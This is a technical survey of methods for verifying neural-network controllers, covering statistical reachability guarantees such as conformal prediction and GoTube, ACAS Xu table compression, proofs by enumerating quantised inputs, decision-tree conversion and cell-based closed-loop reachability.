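Conformal prediction starts from a rough prediction and uses extra runs to decide how much to widen it. The analyst gives each of n calibration runs a score, for instance its largest distance from the prediction. The threshold is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A new run's score is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores, so it stays within the threshold with probability at least 1 − α.

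That probability is an average over all possible calibration sets, so the set the analyst draws may give lower coverage. In *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculate this risk for 100 calibration runs and α = 5%. The usual rule takes the fifth-largest score as the threshold, and the true coverage then falls below 95% for 43.6% of calibration sets. Taking the second-largest score cuts this to 3.7%, which matches the small example because two of the 101 pieces again lie outside. Over 1,000 repeated calibrations, Huang and colleagues measured 44.2% and 3.7%.

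Anyone who computes a reachable set once and relies on it needs the stricter rule. It made the final set 27% larger by volume with 100 calibration runs, but only 3% larger with 5,000. Because each run is scored by its worst moment, one threshold covers the whole run, so a longer horizon doesn't require more runs.

These formulas are easy to misuse. Lin and Bansal's *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) checks sets of dangerous states that a neural network has learned to approximate. An earlier check was so sensitive to outliers that it could shrink the safe region drastically. Lin and Bansal accept a weaker guarantee so that they can tolerate some failures. But according to Dietrich and colleagues, Lin and Bansal set the conformal error rate from the number of failures they had observed, and this rate has to be fixed before seeing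 the results.

A valid version must allow for every possible number of failures, so it divides β by M + 1. Dietrich and colleagues measured the effect of this correction on a chaotic oscillator without a controller, with β set to one in a billion. With 1,500 test runs, the holdout method bounded V by 2.26% and the corrected conformal method by 2.80%. With 15,000 runs, the bounds were 0.73% and 0.84%. They recommend the holdout method or scenario optimisation for obtaining a PAC guarantee, which seems right for a set that is already good.

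### GoTube's statistical tubes

*GoTube* (Gruenbacher, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) makes a stronger claim than a PAC guarantee. With a confidence of 1 − γ, its tube is meant to contain the runs from every start in a ball, rather than from 95% of them. To build the tube at one point in time, it draws starting states from the surface of the ball, simulates a run from each and from the centre, and records the largest distance m between any run and the central one. The tube's radius at that time is m multiplied by a safety factor μ, such as 1.1.

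GoTube then has to decide whether it has drawn enough samples. For each one it computes λ, the factor by which the system stretches small changes in the starting state, and it estimates from all the samples a limit Δ on how fast λ varies. If a sample's own run ends at distance d from the central one, a start at distance r from the sample should end within d + λr + Δr². Setting this equal to μm and solving for r gives

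r = [−λ + √(λ² + 4Δ(μm − d))] / (2Δ).

The starting points within r of the sample form a patch that needs no further checking. GoTube adds samples until these patches cover enough of the surface to reach the chosen confidence. It calculates each radius from the original ball rather than from the previous set, which avoids the wrapping effect.

Computing λ requires the derivatives of the closed loop's equations, including those of the network, so recorded runs alone aren't enough to apply the method. *TubeDAgger* (2025), which uses GoTube to enclose the states that a learned expert policy visits, nevertheless describes GoTube as a method for black-box models.

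| Method | What the analyst needs | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario optimisation | Recorded runs | Independent runs from one distribution, a convex problem |
| Holdout method | Recorded runs, a set fixed before the test | Independent runs from one distribution |
| Conformal prediction | Recorded runs, a score fixed before calibration | Interchangeable runs for the average, independent runs for PAC |
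| GoTube | Equations of motion, the network, derivatives of both | Runs that never meet, samples that represent the stretching well |

The confidence depends on Δ, which is estimated from samples, like DeepNNC's Lipschitz constant. If every sample misses a narrow bump, λ looks the same everywhere, the patches become large, and GoTube stops too early. The stated confidence is therefore valid only under the assumption that the samples capture how the stretching varies.

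Sampling only the surface of the starting set also requires that runs from the surface stay outermost. They do in a smooth continuous-time system, because two runs from different starts never meet, but they may not if the controller holds each action between readings. In the small loop with its bump, the surface of [−1, 1] is just the two end points, which move to −0.5 and 0.5. The interior point 0.75 moves to 0.875, so even unlimited sampling of the surface would miss it.

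Where its assumptions hold, GoTube can follow a system for much longer than older tools. Gruenbacher and colleagues tested it on a pole balanced on a cart by a continuous-time neural network. All four deterministic tools they tried failed before ten seconds, while GoTube completed the run at 95% confidence. For a simple car model, GoTube kept a tight tube for 40 seconds, using 20,000 samples and an hour of computing, while the other tools' tubes grew uncontrollably at about 20 seconds. On a robot arm with a short horizon and a small ball, however, a deterministic tool produced the smaller tube. The number of samples GoTube needs grows quickly with the number of state variables, and also as μ approaches 1 or γ approaches 0.

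### GoTube at ARCH-COMP 2024

GoTube is the only statistical tool to have entered ARCH-COMP's neural-network category up to 2024. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff et al., 2024) lists 24 results for version 2.0, 17 verified and seven falsified, all at 90% confidence. One of the verified results covers the docking spacecraft's motion but not its speed limit. GoTube checked that limit for a starting set with half the radius.

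The table compares some of these results with those of the four white-box tools. Times are in seconds, and a dash means the report lists no result.

| Task | GoTube | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | verified, 7.9 | proved, 214.9 | proved, 3,465.2 | smaller start, 10.4 | unknown |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" | verified, 5.7 | unknown | proved, 68.5 | proved, 1,520.1 | unknown |
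| Navigation, standard network | verified, 5.0 | unknown | proved, 130.1 | not proved | unknown |
| Navigation, robust network | verified, 5.0 | proved, 13.9 | proved, 20.7 | proved, 4.5 | proved, 1,903.2 |
| Cart and pole | verified, 39.9 | smaller start, 26.1 | unknown | – | unknown |
| Cruise control | verified, 90.5 | proved, 4.7 | proved, 2.6 | proved, 0.8 | proved, 25.0 |

GoTube was the fastest tool on the quadrotor, where white-box tools have to propagate large sets in 12 variables, and the slowest on cruise control, which white-box tools handle easily. It took the same time on both navigation networks because it only runs the network, so robust training doesn't make it faster. It was also the only tool to verify the cart and pole from the full starting set.

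Manzanas Lopez and colleagues call the results impressive but warn that the comparison may not be fair, because a 90% confidence level is not a proof. If the tubes only just met that level, on average one or two of the 16 verified specifications would rest on a tube that misses some states. But every white-box tool that settled one of these tasks reached the same verdict. For many tasks, GoTube also computed the reachable set only at selected times, leaving the times between them unchecked. Version 2.0 accepts ordinary networks whose actions stay fixed between readings, but its description doesn't cover how it handles runs that meet.

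The tool didn't return the next year. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) lists five entrants, all of them white-box. The four entrants in 2026 were also white-box.

### Recent experiments with learned controllers

Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, train a controller for a plant whose equations nobody has written down. Their method, ReCORS, trains one network to predict the plant's next state and another to control it. Conformal prediction, calibrated on 1,000 real runs, supplies a margin around each predicted run. They then draw 2,000 new starting states and count the share p whose predicted run, margin included, avoids every unsafe state. Their lower bound on the probability of a safe run is

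(p − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))) · (1 − α)(1 − δ),

with N = 2,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The square root allows for the finite number of starts and α for runs that leave their margin.

ReCORS was tested in seven settings, including drones, lane following and a navigation task with 72 state variables. On the cart and pole, none of the five rival training methods had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps, while ReCORS had one for at least 50. Two rivals also did well on the drones, but mainly because their drones had learned to stay in place, which earned almost no reward.

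These guarantees are rather weak. Even if all 2,000 starts pass, the formula gives only 83%. Counting safe runs directly would give a much stronger guarantee. If all 1,000 calibration runs were safe, the holdout formula would put the probability of a safe run at 99.7% or more, with 95% confidence. Using a learned model to judge a finished controller therefore seems to weaken the guarantee considerably. The margins are more useful during training, where a differentiable version of them pushes the controller away from unsafe states. The competing controllers were not trained this way, so some of the gap in verified steps may reflect how well the model predicts each controller rather than how safe the controller is.

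The theorem behind the formula also assumes that the margin's guarantee holds for every fixed starting state, whereas conformal prediction provides it only on average over starting states. Subtracting α instead of multiplying by 1 − α corrects this, because a run can be unsafe only if its margin touches an unsafe state or the run leaves its margin. When nearly all starting states pass, the correction changes the result by less than one percentage point.

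Researchers also use sampled runs to measure how loose white-box sets are. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) analyses controllers that act on camera images, with a learned model in place of the camera. It compares four white-box methods on ten boxes of starting states. Nobody knows the exact reachable sets, so it simulates 4,096 runs from a box and treats the region they span as the exact set.

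If those initial states are drawn independently at random, the sampled range of one variable at one moment misses at most about 0.12% of the probability, with 95% confidence. That is good enough for comparing tools, but the missing 0.12% could include a state far outside the sampled range, which would make a white-box set look looser than it is.

### When deployment differs from the sample

All the PAC guarantees above assume that new runs come from the same distribution as the sampled ones. In the small loop with the wider bump, 2.8% of runs exceed the ±0.6 limit when the starts are uniform on [−1, 1]. If the loop is later used only with starts between 0.7 and 0.8, 55% of runs exceed the limit, although the network, the plant and the permitted starting set are the same. A proof for every start in [−1, 1] would cover both uses.

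The guarantee can allow for a limited shift in the distribution. If the probability of any event differs by at most τ between the sampled and the new distribution, a new run leaves the set with probability at most ε + τ, where ε is the bound under the sampled distribution. If instead no outcome becomes more than r times as likely, the bound is rε. Moving the initial states to [0.7, 0.8] makes those states 20 times as likely, so a 5% bound becomes 100%.

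Weighted conformal prediction corrects for a known shift by giving more weight to calibration runs that resemble the new ones. It requires the ratio between the old and new probabilities, and enough calibration runs in the region where the new runs will start. If the new runs start between 0.7 and 0.8, only about five of 100 uniformly sampled calibration runs start there. Five scores are too few for a 95% guarantee, so the method would have to return an infinite range.

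To reduce the problem, Huang and colleagues fit a linear model to recorded runs and use it to compute zonotopes that cover every allowed starting state and input. They then calibrate only the model's prediction error, which changes less with the controller and starting state. If the model is exact, that error is only noise, which is the same for any controller and starting state.

The experiment used a linear system with five state variables over five steps, with 100 runs for training, 100 for calibration, and a target of 95%. Two simpler methods calibrate the states themselves, one using the model and one without it. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 test runs that stayed inside the sets, averaged over 20 calibrations.

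| Test runs | Calibrated error | Calibrated states, with model | Calibrated states, no model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution | 100.00 | 98.2 | 97.7 |
| Starts only at the corners | 99.98 | 62.1 | 73.8 |
| Different controller | 100.00 | 97.0 | 83.0 |
| Corner starts and extreme constant inputs | 100.00 | 66.7 | 11.3 |

The protection made the final set about six times as large by volume, or about 40% wider in each dimension. The protection also depends on the quality of the model. If the model's error can contribute up to ρ to the score, the threshold has to rise by 2ρ, and Huang and colleagues leave finding ρ from data to future work. A change in the noise would also break the guarantee.

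The sets stay valid under any controller because they allow every permitted input at every step, but they therefore ignore how the actual neural-network controller reacts. In the small loop, with inputs anywhere in [−1, 1], they would grow to ±6 after ten steps, while the real network brings the state within 0.001 of zero. The sets can show that a plant is safe under any controller, but not that a particular controller keeps it safe when others might not. To show that, the analyst has to sample new runs with the actual controller, and again after each retraining.

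## How a finite decision table turns queries into a proof

If a controller rounds its input to one of finitely many values before acting, an analyst can test every possible input by querying each of those values. The original ACAS Xu table is such a controller.

### From dynamic programming to 45 networks

The designers of ACAS Xu treated collision avoidance as a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to various next states with known probabilities and earns a reward or penalty. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, give the equation that the score Q of an action a in a state s has to satisfy:

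Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) · max Q(s′, a′).

Here R is the immediate reward, T is the probability of moving to state s′, and γ sets how much later rewards count. The sum runs over all next states, and the maximum over all actions available there. Value iteration, a form of dynamic programming, starts with rough scores and recomputes the right-hand side for every state and action until the scores settle. The controller then picks the action with the highest score. This calculation needs a finite list of states, so the designers laid a grid over the possible encounters.

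The ACAS Xu grid has seven dimensions: the distance to the intruder, two angles, two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. Each grid point has five scores, one for "clear of conflict" and four for weak and strong turns to the left and right. According to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018), the full table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Dropping grid points where the scores vary smoothly left 120 million points and 600 million scores, or just over two gigabytes. That was still too much for certified aircraft computers, and Julian and colleagues aimed for less than 120 megabytes.

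The first attempt used decision trees, but trees of up to 100 megabytes gave different advice from the table at more than 6% of grid points. A network with six hidden layers differed at only 2% and took 2.4 megabytes. It needed a special training penalty because a small error in the scores can swap the best and second-best advice. The network kept 72–74% of the table's turning advice with an ordinary penalty and 90–94% with the special one.

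The single network took 50 times as long to run as a table lookup. Julian and colleagues therefore trained 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advice and time to loss of vertical separation. The small networks together are about as large as the single network, but only one runs for each state, so computing the advice takes slightly less time than a table lookup.

Compressing the table into a network made verification harder. The table has answers only at its grid points, and ACAS Xu uses the nearest one for states in between, so checking every entry checks every answer the table can give. A network computes a new answer for each state between grid points, and nobody can list all of those states. Julian and colleagues measured the 2% error only at the grid points. The network's answers in between may be an improvement on average. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, near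 mid-air collisions were 18% less likely with the single network than with the table, and Julian and colleagues credit the network's smoother behaviour between grid points. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a white-box solver for ReLU networks and tested it on the prototype's networks. The properties it tested became the standard ones for later verifiers.

### Why rounding the input makes enumeration a proof

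Jia and Rinard keep the network but return to a finite list of inputs. Let f be the network, and let q round every input to a member of a finite set S. The quantised controller is

f_q(x) = f(q(x)).

If the permitted values are evenly spaced, with step s and offset b, then q(x) = s · round((x − b)/s) + b. If they are unevenly spaced, q(x) is the permitted value nearest to x. With several inputs, q rounds each separately.

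Suppose a property requires the controller's output to lie in an allowed set R whenever x lies in a region P. Let S_P be the set of values q(x) for x in P. This set is finite because it is a subset of S. The property holds for f_q exactly when f(v) lies in R for every v in S_P.

If f(v) is allowed for every v in S_P, the property holds, because each x in P has its rounded value q(x) in S_P, so f(q(x)) is allowed. If f(v) is not allowed for some v in S_P, then v is the rounded value of some x in P, and the controller violates the property at that x. At most |S| queries therefore decide whether the property holds, and the method is both sound and complete. The argument doesn't depend on layers, weights or activation functions, so it works for any deterministic program.

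The narrow spike from the impossibility argument can still exist in f. If it lies between the permitted values, it has no effect on the controller, because the rounding step never passes the network an input on the spike. If it includes a permitted value, the query at that value reveals it.

Some properties link the output to the exact input rather than to its rounded value. The queries give a constant action on each cell, the set of inputs that round to the same value, so the rest of the check doesn't involve the network. In the small loop with the bump, let q round x to the nearest multiple of 0.1. The 21 queries from −1 to 1 all return u = −q(x), because none lands on the bump. An x in the cell around v differs from v by at most 0.05, so the next state x − 0.5v lies within 0.05 of 0.5v. In the two end cells, x can't go beyond ±1, so the next state stays within ±0.5. Across all 21 cells,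 the next state lies in [−0.5, 0.5], which proves the limit of ±0.6.

The same 21 runs that proved nothing about the unrounded network prove the rounded one safe, because rounding has removed the bump from the controller. Rounding also makes the controller less precise. Any x within 0.05 of zero rounds to zero and gets no correction, so the state can stop there instead of continuing towards zero.

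The analyst has to know q and be sure that the deployed system applies it. Queries can't establish this, because a system might round almost everywhere and still behave differently in a narrow strip. But the rounding step is a few lines of ordinary code, which is much easier to inspect than the weights.

### Which numbers to round

Rounding a network's weights, or "quantising" it, which engineers often do so that it runs on cheaper hardware, doesn't produce a finite table. The original small network has only the weights 1 and −1, which fit in two bits, and it still gives a different action for every x. Rounding the output instead leaves finitely many actions, but the boundaries between them can lie anywhere, so a dangerous action can still occupy a strip that no query hits.

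Kresse and Lampert (2025), in *Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware*, separately varied the precision of the inputs, internal numbers and outputs in controllers for five simulated robots. Two or three bits were enough for the weights and internal values. The inputs needed three to eight bits, depending on the robot, and when a rounded controller performed worse than the full-precision one, input precision was usually the limiting factor. Unfortunately, input rounding is the one kind that enumeration needs. They suggest that an error in the first layer makes similar sensor readings indistinguishable, while deeper layers spread the information over many neurons and tolerate coarser numbers.

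The inputs must be rounded coarsely enough for a computer to check every combination. The rounding a computer already does when it stores numbers is too fine, because an ordinary network with five 32-bit inputs has 2¹⁶⁰ input combinations.

### Nearest point or interpolation

A table can also answer by interpolation, which blends the values at the surrounding grid points. The output then varies continuously, and checking the advice at the grid points may no longer be enough. Suppose two neighbouring grid points have these scores:

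| | Turn left | Turn right | Clear of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| First point | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Second point | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Halfway, interpolated | 5 | 5 | 8 |

The advice is "left" at the first point and "right" at the second, but halfway between them it is "clear of conflict", which neither point gives. This can't happen with nearest-point lookup.

Some guarantees still hold under interpolation. If one action scores highest at every surrounding grid point, it also scores highest in any weighted average of their scores, so "always turn left" carries over to the points between them. As the example shows, "never say clear of conflict" can fail between grid points even when it holds at all of them. If the table stores a numerical action instead of scores, the interpolated action lies between the smallest and largest surrounding values, which gives a sound range for each cell. These guarantees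 don't apply to an unrounded network.

ACAS Xu looks up scores at the nearest grid point, but it still blends them. Because its sensors are imperfect, it considers several possible states, weights each state's scores by how likely that state is, and picks the action with the highest total. Julian and colleagues trained their networks to reproduce the scores partly for this reason. A proof about the advice at single grid points therefore applies to the complete system only for properties that still hold after blending.

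### Jia and Rinard's comparison with ReluVal

Jia and Rinard tested enumeration on the substitute networks they had trained. For one previous advice and one time to loss of vertical separation, the grid has

32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 points.

They checked the ninth property from *Reluplex*, which is the slowest for many verifiers to check. It requires the network to advise a strong left turn when an intruder is nearby, even if the previous advice was a weak right. For comparison, they ran ReluVal, a white-box verifier that propagates intervals through the layers. ReluVal used several processor cores, while enumeration used one.

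| | Small network (5 layers of 50 neurons) | Large network (7 layers of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the table | 96.87% | 98.54% |
| ReluVal, one property | 0.62 s | 171 s |
| Enumeration, all grid points | 0.38 s | 0.87 s |
| Enumeration, 60 points for this property | 0.002 s | 0.002 s |

ReluVal took about 275 times as long on the large network as on the small one, while full enumeration took a little over twice as long. The answers from one pass over the grid can also be reused to check any number of further properties. Because the analyst can run the actual flight software, the result doesn't depend on a verifier's model of the computer's arithmetic.

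But the two methods checked different controllers. ReluVal checked the unrounded network on every real-valued input, while enumeration checked the network with its inputs rounded first. A network with a spike between grid points would fail the first check and pass the second, and both verdicts would be correct. The paper gives times but no verdicts, so we can't tell whether the two agreed here. The speed-up holds if the developer is willing to deploy the rounding step, which adds about 2% to the running time.

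The rounding is also fairly coarse. The angles are nine degrees apart, so the controller can't distinguish an intruder dead ahead from one four degrees to the side. Jia and Rinard argue that the accuracy is acceptable because the original table also used the nearest point and worked well in simulation. They add that a developer could choose a denser grid than the table's and use the network to fill in the extra points.

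The figure of 60 points seems too low. It counts only the grid points inside the property's region, but the proof must cover every grid point to which a state in that region can round. The region includes bearings from −0.4 to −0.14 radians, and those between −0.4 and −0.393 round to −0.471, which is outside the region. Including that value brings the count to 90. A proof that omitted the extra points would have a gap, though checking them would add little time and the full pass covers them anyway.

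### From a list of errors to a corrected controller

Enumeration gives the developer a complete list of the grid points where the network and table disagree. For the small network above, the list has about 27,000 points, or 3.13% of the grid. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) studies a design that stores this list with the table's advice for each point. At run time the system looks up its input in the list, uses the stored advice if it finds an entry, and otherwise runs the network. The combination matches the table at every grid point, however poor the network is, but a poorer network needs a longer list.

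They applied this to two open-source relatives of ACAS X. The horizontal one has 40 networks with 53,792 grid points each, and the vertical one has nine networks with about four million points each. The best designs had three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 neurons and were right on at least 97% of the grid. Training the networks to output only the best advice, instead of all the scores, made the list shorter. But a network trained that way does not output the scores that ACAS Xu blends.

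An earlier version of the design used a stronger check. It divided part of the ACAS Xu input space into 304,000 boxes and used white-box tools to try to prove that the network agreed with the table throughout each box. Boxes that failed went into the list. That proof covers states between grid points without rounding, whereas the check by Christensen and colleagues covers them only if the system first rounds its input to the grid.

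High average agreement can hide errors where they matter most. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the public ACAS Xu networks with the tables. The networks matched the table on 92% to 99% of states where its advice is "clear of conflict", but on only 57% to 70% of states where its advice is a turn. Julian and colleagues had reported 90% to 94% for turns, though for a different network. Some of the disagreement probably comes from changes to the table, since the newer tables cover about 90 million states for each of the five previous advices, while the older one had 120 million states in total.

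A network that agrees with the table can still be unsafe, because the table itself may violate safety properties. Boniol and colleagues checked the ten *Reluplex* properties on the five tables and found that four fail on at least one table. *Reluplex* had tested most of its properties on only a few of the 45 networks, so not every failure contradicts an earlier proof. But for each failure, someone has to decide whether the table or the property is wrong.

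To make these checks, they turned each table into a binary decision diagram, which tests one bit of the input at a time, like a decision tree, but stores identical subtrees only once. They numbered the values along each dimension and encoded the numbers in 30 bits in total, using a code in which neighbouring values differ in a single bit. Neighbouring states usually get the same advice, so large parts of the diagram are identical. Each table shrank from 944 megabytes to between 1.8 and 2.8 megabytes, without changing any advice.

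Checking a property means intersecting two sets, the states to which the property applies and the states where the table gives forbidden advice. If the intersection is empty, the property holds. Otherwise, every state in it is a counterexample. Boniol and colleagues say that checking the raw table is prohibitive, but that seems too pessimistic. At the speed Jia and Rinard ran their small network, 90 million states would take about 40 seconds. The diagram's main advantage is that it is small enough to use on board an aircraft, though it stores the advice without the scores, so it can't be used to combine scores for several intruders, which is its main drawback.

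### Controllers trained as tables

Some recent controllers learn from the start with rounded inputs. Kresse and Lampert (2025), in *Differentiable Weightless Controllers*, compare each input with 63 thresholds, which sorts it into one of 64 intervals, and pass the resulting bits through two layers of small lookup tables. Training adjusts the entries of these tables and the connections between them. On four of five simulated robots the controllers earned about as much reward as ordinary networks, and on the fifth about a third less. Such a controller is constant on every cell by design, so nobody has to add a rounding step afterwards. (BBReach, described earlier, relies on the same property.)

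A controller with cells is also easier to repair. Retraining an ordinary network to fix one mistake can change its behaviour anywhere. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) instead attach a small circuit that detects particular cells and adds a stored correction to the action there, leaving the controller unchanged everywhere else.

In one test by Kresse and colleagues, a simulated car showed no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 random runs, but a closed-loop analysis could not certify it as safe. Changing the action in 39 cells was enough for a proof and took 42 seconds, including the analysis. The random runs almost never entered some of these cells, so the faults may have been real but rare, or only artefacts of over-approximation. In a spacecraft-docking task, the researchers changed 3,309 of more than 330 million cells in the controller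 that had behaved worst.

### Decision trees

A decision tree also divides the state space into finitely many regions. Each inner node compares an input with a threshold, and each leaf gives an action. A grid that is fine anywhere along a dimension has to be fine everywhere along it, but a tree can use large regions where the action stays the same and small ones near boundaries between actions. If the tree is small, an engineer can also follow the path to a leaf and see which comparisons led to an action. The software for the ACAS Xu decision diagrams has about 1.5 million lines, too many to read this way.

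If each test checks only one input, the leaves are boxes, and a reachability tool can cut sets of states along the boxes' edges without error. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) does this at every step, so that each piece has a single known action, and then applies the plant's equations to each piece. It drops any piece that lies inside another piece with the same action. If a piece reaches an unsafe state, it traces the piece back several steps and retrains the tree with extra training from those earlier states.

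They tested the procedure on two small control problems. In the first, a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In 53 of 60 runs, the procedure turned unsafe trees into ones proved to succeed from all the standard starting positions. The 60 runs include pruned and unpruned versions of the same trees, so they aren't independent. The second problem, balancing a pole on a cart, was harder. Retraining raised the average number of steps proved safe from 64 to at least 93, out of 200. Some of the original trees had earned nearly the maximum reward, but none of those was proved safe for all 200 steps, and one was proved safe for only 27.

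These trees replace the neural network. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree Controllers*, convert an existing one instead. Their method works for ReLU networks that score a fixed list of actions and choose the highest. Starting with the whole input space, it applies three rules:

1. If some ReLU can be both on and off in the current region, split the region where it switches.
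2. If every ReLU is fixed but two actions can still win, split where their scores are equal.
3. Otherwise, make the region a leaf with the winning action.

In the paper's example, a network with one hidden neuron gives the three actions the scores 0.001, 0 and ReLU(x). The first rule splits at x = 0. Below 0, the scores are 0.001, 0 and 0, so the first action scores highest. Above 0, the third score is x, and the second rule splits at x = 0.001. The finished tree has three leaves and chooses the third action exactly when x is above 0.001.

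The tree gives the same action as the network for every input, with no rounding. Its tests compare weighted sums of inputs with a threshold, so its regions have slanted sides and are harder to read than boxes. For n inputs, m actions and Nₗ neurons in hidden layer l, the number of nodes grows at most in proportion to

2ᵐ · Πₗ (Nₗⁿ / n!).

This is polynomial in the width of the layers, but the exponent grows with the number of inputs and layers. Verifying the tree was up to 21 times as fast as verifying the network on the car-in-a-valley problem, and up to twice as fast on the pole problem. The networks were small, with at most a few dozen neurons per layer.

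Chang and colleagues need the weights to find where each ReLU switches. For a quantised controller, queries are enough because they fill in the complete table, and an algorithm can then search for a tree that reproduces it. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) studies this search for trees of a fixed shape. A solver either finds tests and actions that reproduce the given decisions exactly or returns a reason why no tree of that shape can.

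## Closed-loop proofs with a quantised controller

Querying every cell of a quantised controller shows every action it can take, but not where the plant ends up after many steps. All states in a cell get the same action, but because they start at different points, the plant usually moves them into several other cells, where they get different actions at the next step. A closed-loop proof therefore has to follow whole sets of states across cell borders.

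### Following the small loop from cell to cell

We divide the small loop's range [−1, 1] into four cells and query the original network at the centre of each. The plant then shifts every state in a cell by half the action the network outputs at that cell's centre.

| Cell | Action at the centre | Next set |
|---|---|---|
| [−1, −0.5) | 0.75 | [−0.625, −0.125) |
| [−0.5, 0) | 0.25 | [−0.375, 0.125) |
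| [0, 0.5) | −0.25 | [−0.125, 0.375) |
| [0.5, 1] | −0.75 | [0.125, 0.625] |

Together the four sets fill [−0.625, 0.625], which is the exact set of next states for the quantised loop. It is wider than the original loop's [−0.5, 0.5] because the quantised controller can't correct differences between states in the same cell.

The last set in the table straddles the border at 0.5, so at the second step part of it gets the action −0.25 and part gets −0.75. Cutting the sets at the borders and shifting each part gives [−0.375, 0.375] after two steps, [−0.25, 0.25] after three and [−0.125, 0.125] after four. The set then stops shrinking. For example, a state at 0.12 moves to −0.005 and back to 0.12 indefinitely. The quantised loop therefore never meets the goal [−0.1, 0.1], which the original loop met at step four. The analysis has added no error here, since the coarser controller really behaves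 this way.

For the network with the bump, the query at 0.75 lands on the peak and returns 0.25. The quantised controller applies that action to the whole cell, which moves to [0.625, 1.125]. A fault that occupied a strip 0.1 wide now affects a cell 0.5 wide, and the state can leave [−1, 1], while the unrounded loop reaches 0.875 at most. The same bump had no effect when we rounded to multiples of 0.1, so rounding can remove a fault or spread it, depending on where the queried points fall.

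### Tables for an unmodified network

An analyst with the weights can also build a table for a network that doesn't round its inputs, but some cells will then have more than one possible action. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, divide the state space into cells and run a white-box verifier on each. For every action, the verifier determines whether any state in the cell gets it. If A(S) is the resulting set of possible actions in cell S, and g is the plant's equation for one step, the cells reachable at the next step are all those that overlap

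{ g(s, a) : s in S, a in A(S) }

for some currently reachable cell S. The analyst fills in the table once and can then try different assumptions about the plant without analysing the network again.

This method adds extra states at every step, because it replaces the region the plant can reach with all the cells that region touches. In the small loop with four cells, the original network's actions on the cell [0.5, 1] range from −1 to −0.5, which puts the next state in [0, 0.75]. That region overlaps the cell, so the cell leads back to itself and stays on the list forever. With cells 0.1 wide, the same method shows that the state ends up within ±0.2. Julian and Kochenderfer therefore keep splitting any cell that leads back to itself.

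The method was first tried on the car-in-a-valley problem, with a controller that chooses among three actions. The table for 341,523 cells was filled in three ways.

| Method | Possible actions found, all cells | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random queries per cell | 344,126 | 173 s |
| ReluVal | 344,127 | 73 s |
| Reluplex | 344,130 | 57,360 s |

About 34 million random queries missed one action in one cell, so a proof based on the table would have a gap. Reluplex reported three extra actions, which occur just outside the borders of their cells and disappear with a stricter numerical tolerance. ReluVal was correct and faster than sampling. Fewer than 1% of the cells allow more than one action, so the network's table is close to that of a quantised controller.

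Once the table was complete, proving that the car reaches the top from every position and speed took only a few seconds. The proof still held when an unknown disturbance changed the engine's push by up to a quarter of its full strength. In simulations where the disturbance always opposed the engine, the car still reached the top with disturbances of up to about half the engine's full strength. Over-approximation accounts for part of the difference.

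The second test was VerticalCAS, a simplified collision-avoidance system that tells a pilot to climb or descend. Using 3.65 million cells and 175 CPU-hours of Reluplex, the analysis proved that the aircraft avoids an intruder in level flight if the pilot's accelerations stay within stated limits. The proof failed when the pilot could react up to three seconds late. A pilot just below the intruder might keep climbing after the system advises a descent, and end up above the intruder. The system then advises a climb, but the pilot may follow the earlier advice to descend, and the cycle repeats. Limiting the system to at most one reversal of its advice restored the proof.

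*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) applies the method to HorizontalCAS, which advises turns, and also allows for sensor errors. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) uses the same kind of table for a controller that takes camera images as input. A second network generates the image for each state. Together the two networks map a state to an action, so a verifier can list the actions possible in each cell.

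A complete table also covers cells the system never enters. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by starting from the initial states and running the verifier only on boxes the system might reach. It stores each box with the advice in force and merges two boxes only if their advice is the same. It also encloses the motion between readings, which the table method of Julian and Kochenderfer leaves out.

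Clavière and colleagues tested this on the public ACAS Xu networks, with both aircraft at the same altitude and at fixed speeds. The intruder first appears 8,000 feet away, and they divided its possible positions and headings into 198,764 boxes. After about 12 days on 24 processor cores, they had proved 90.3% of the starting states safe and left the rest undecided. The proof succeeded for only about 75% of starts with the intruder approaching from the front left or front right. If the controller is constant in each cell, one query per cell is enough to find the possible advice.

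### How BBReach works

The rounding layer in BBReach gives the network both ends of the cell that contains the current state. For a state variable x with lower limit L and cells of width d, it computes

lower end = L + d⌊(x − L)/d⌋ and upper end = lower end + d,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With cells 0.1 wide, the state (0.35, 0.25) becomes the four numbers 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3. Training includes this layer, whereas Jia and Rinard could add their rounding afterwards because their training data already lay on the same grid.

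For each time step, Tian and colleagues repeat four operations:

1. Cut every box in the current set along the cell borders.
2. Query the network at one state in each piece.
3. Enclose all the states the plant can reach from the piece under that action.
4. Merge neighbouring boxes.

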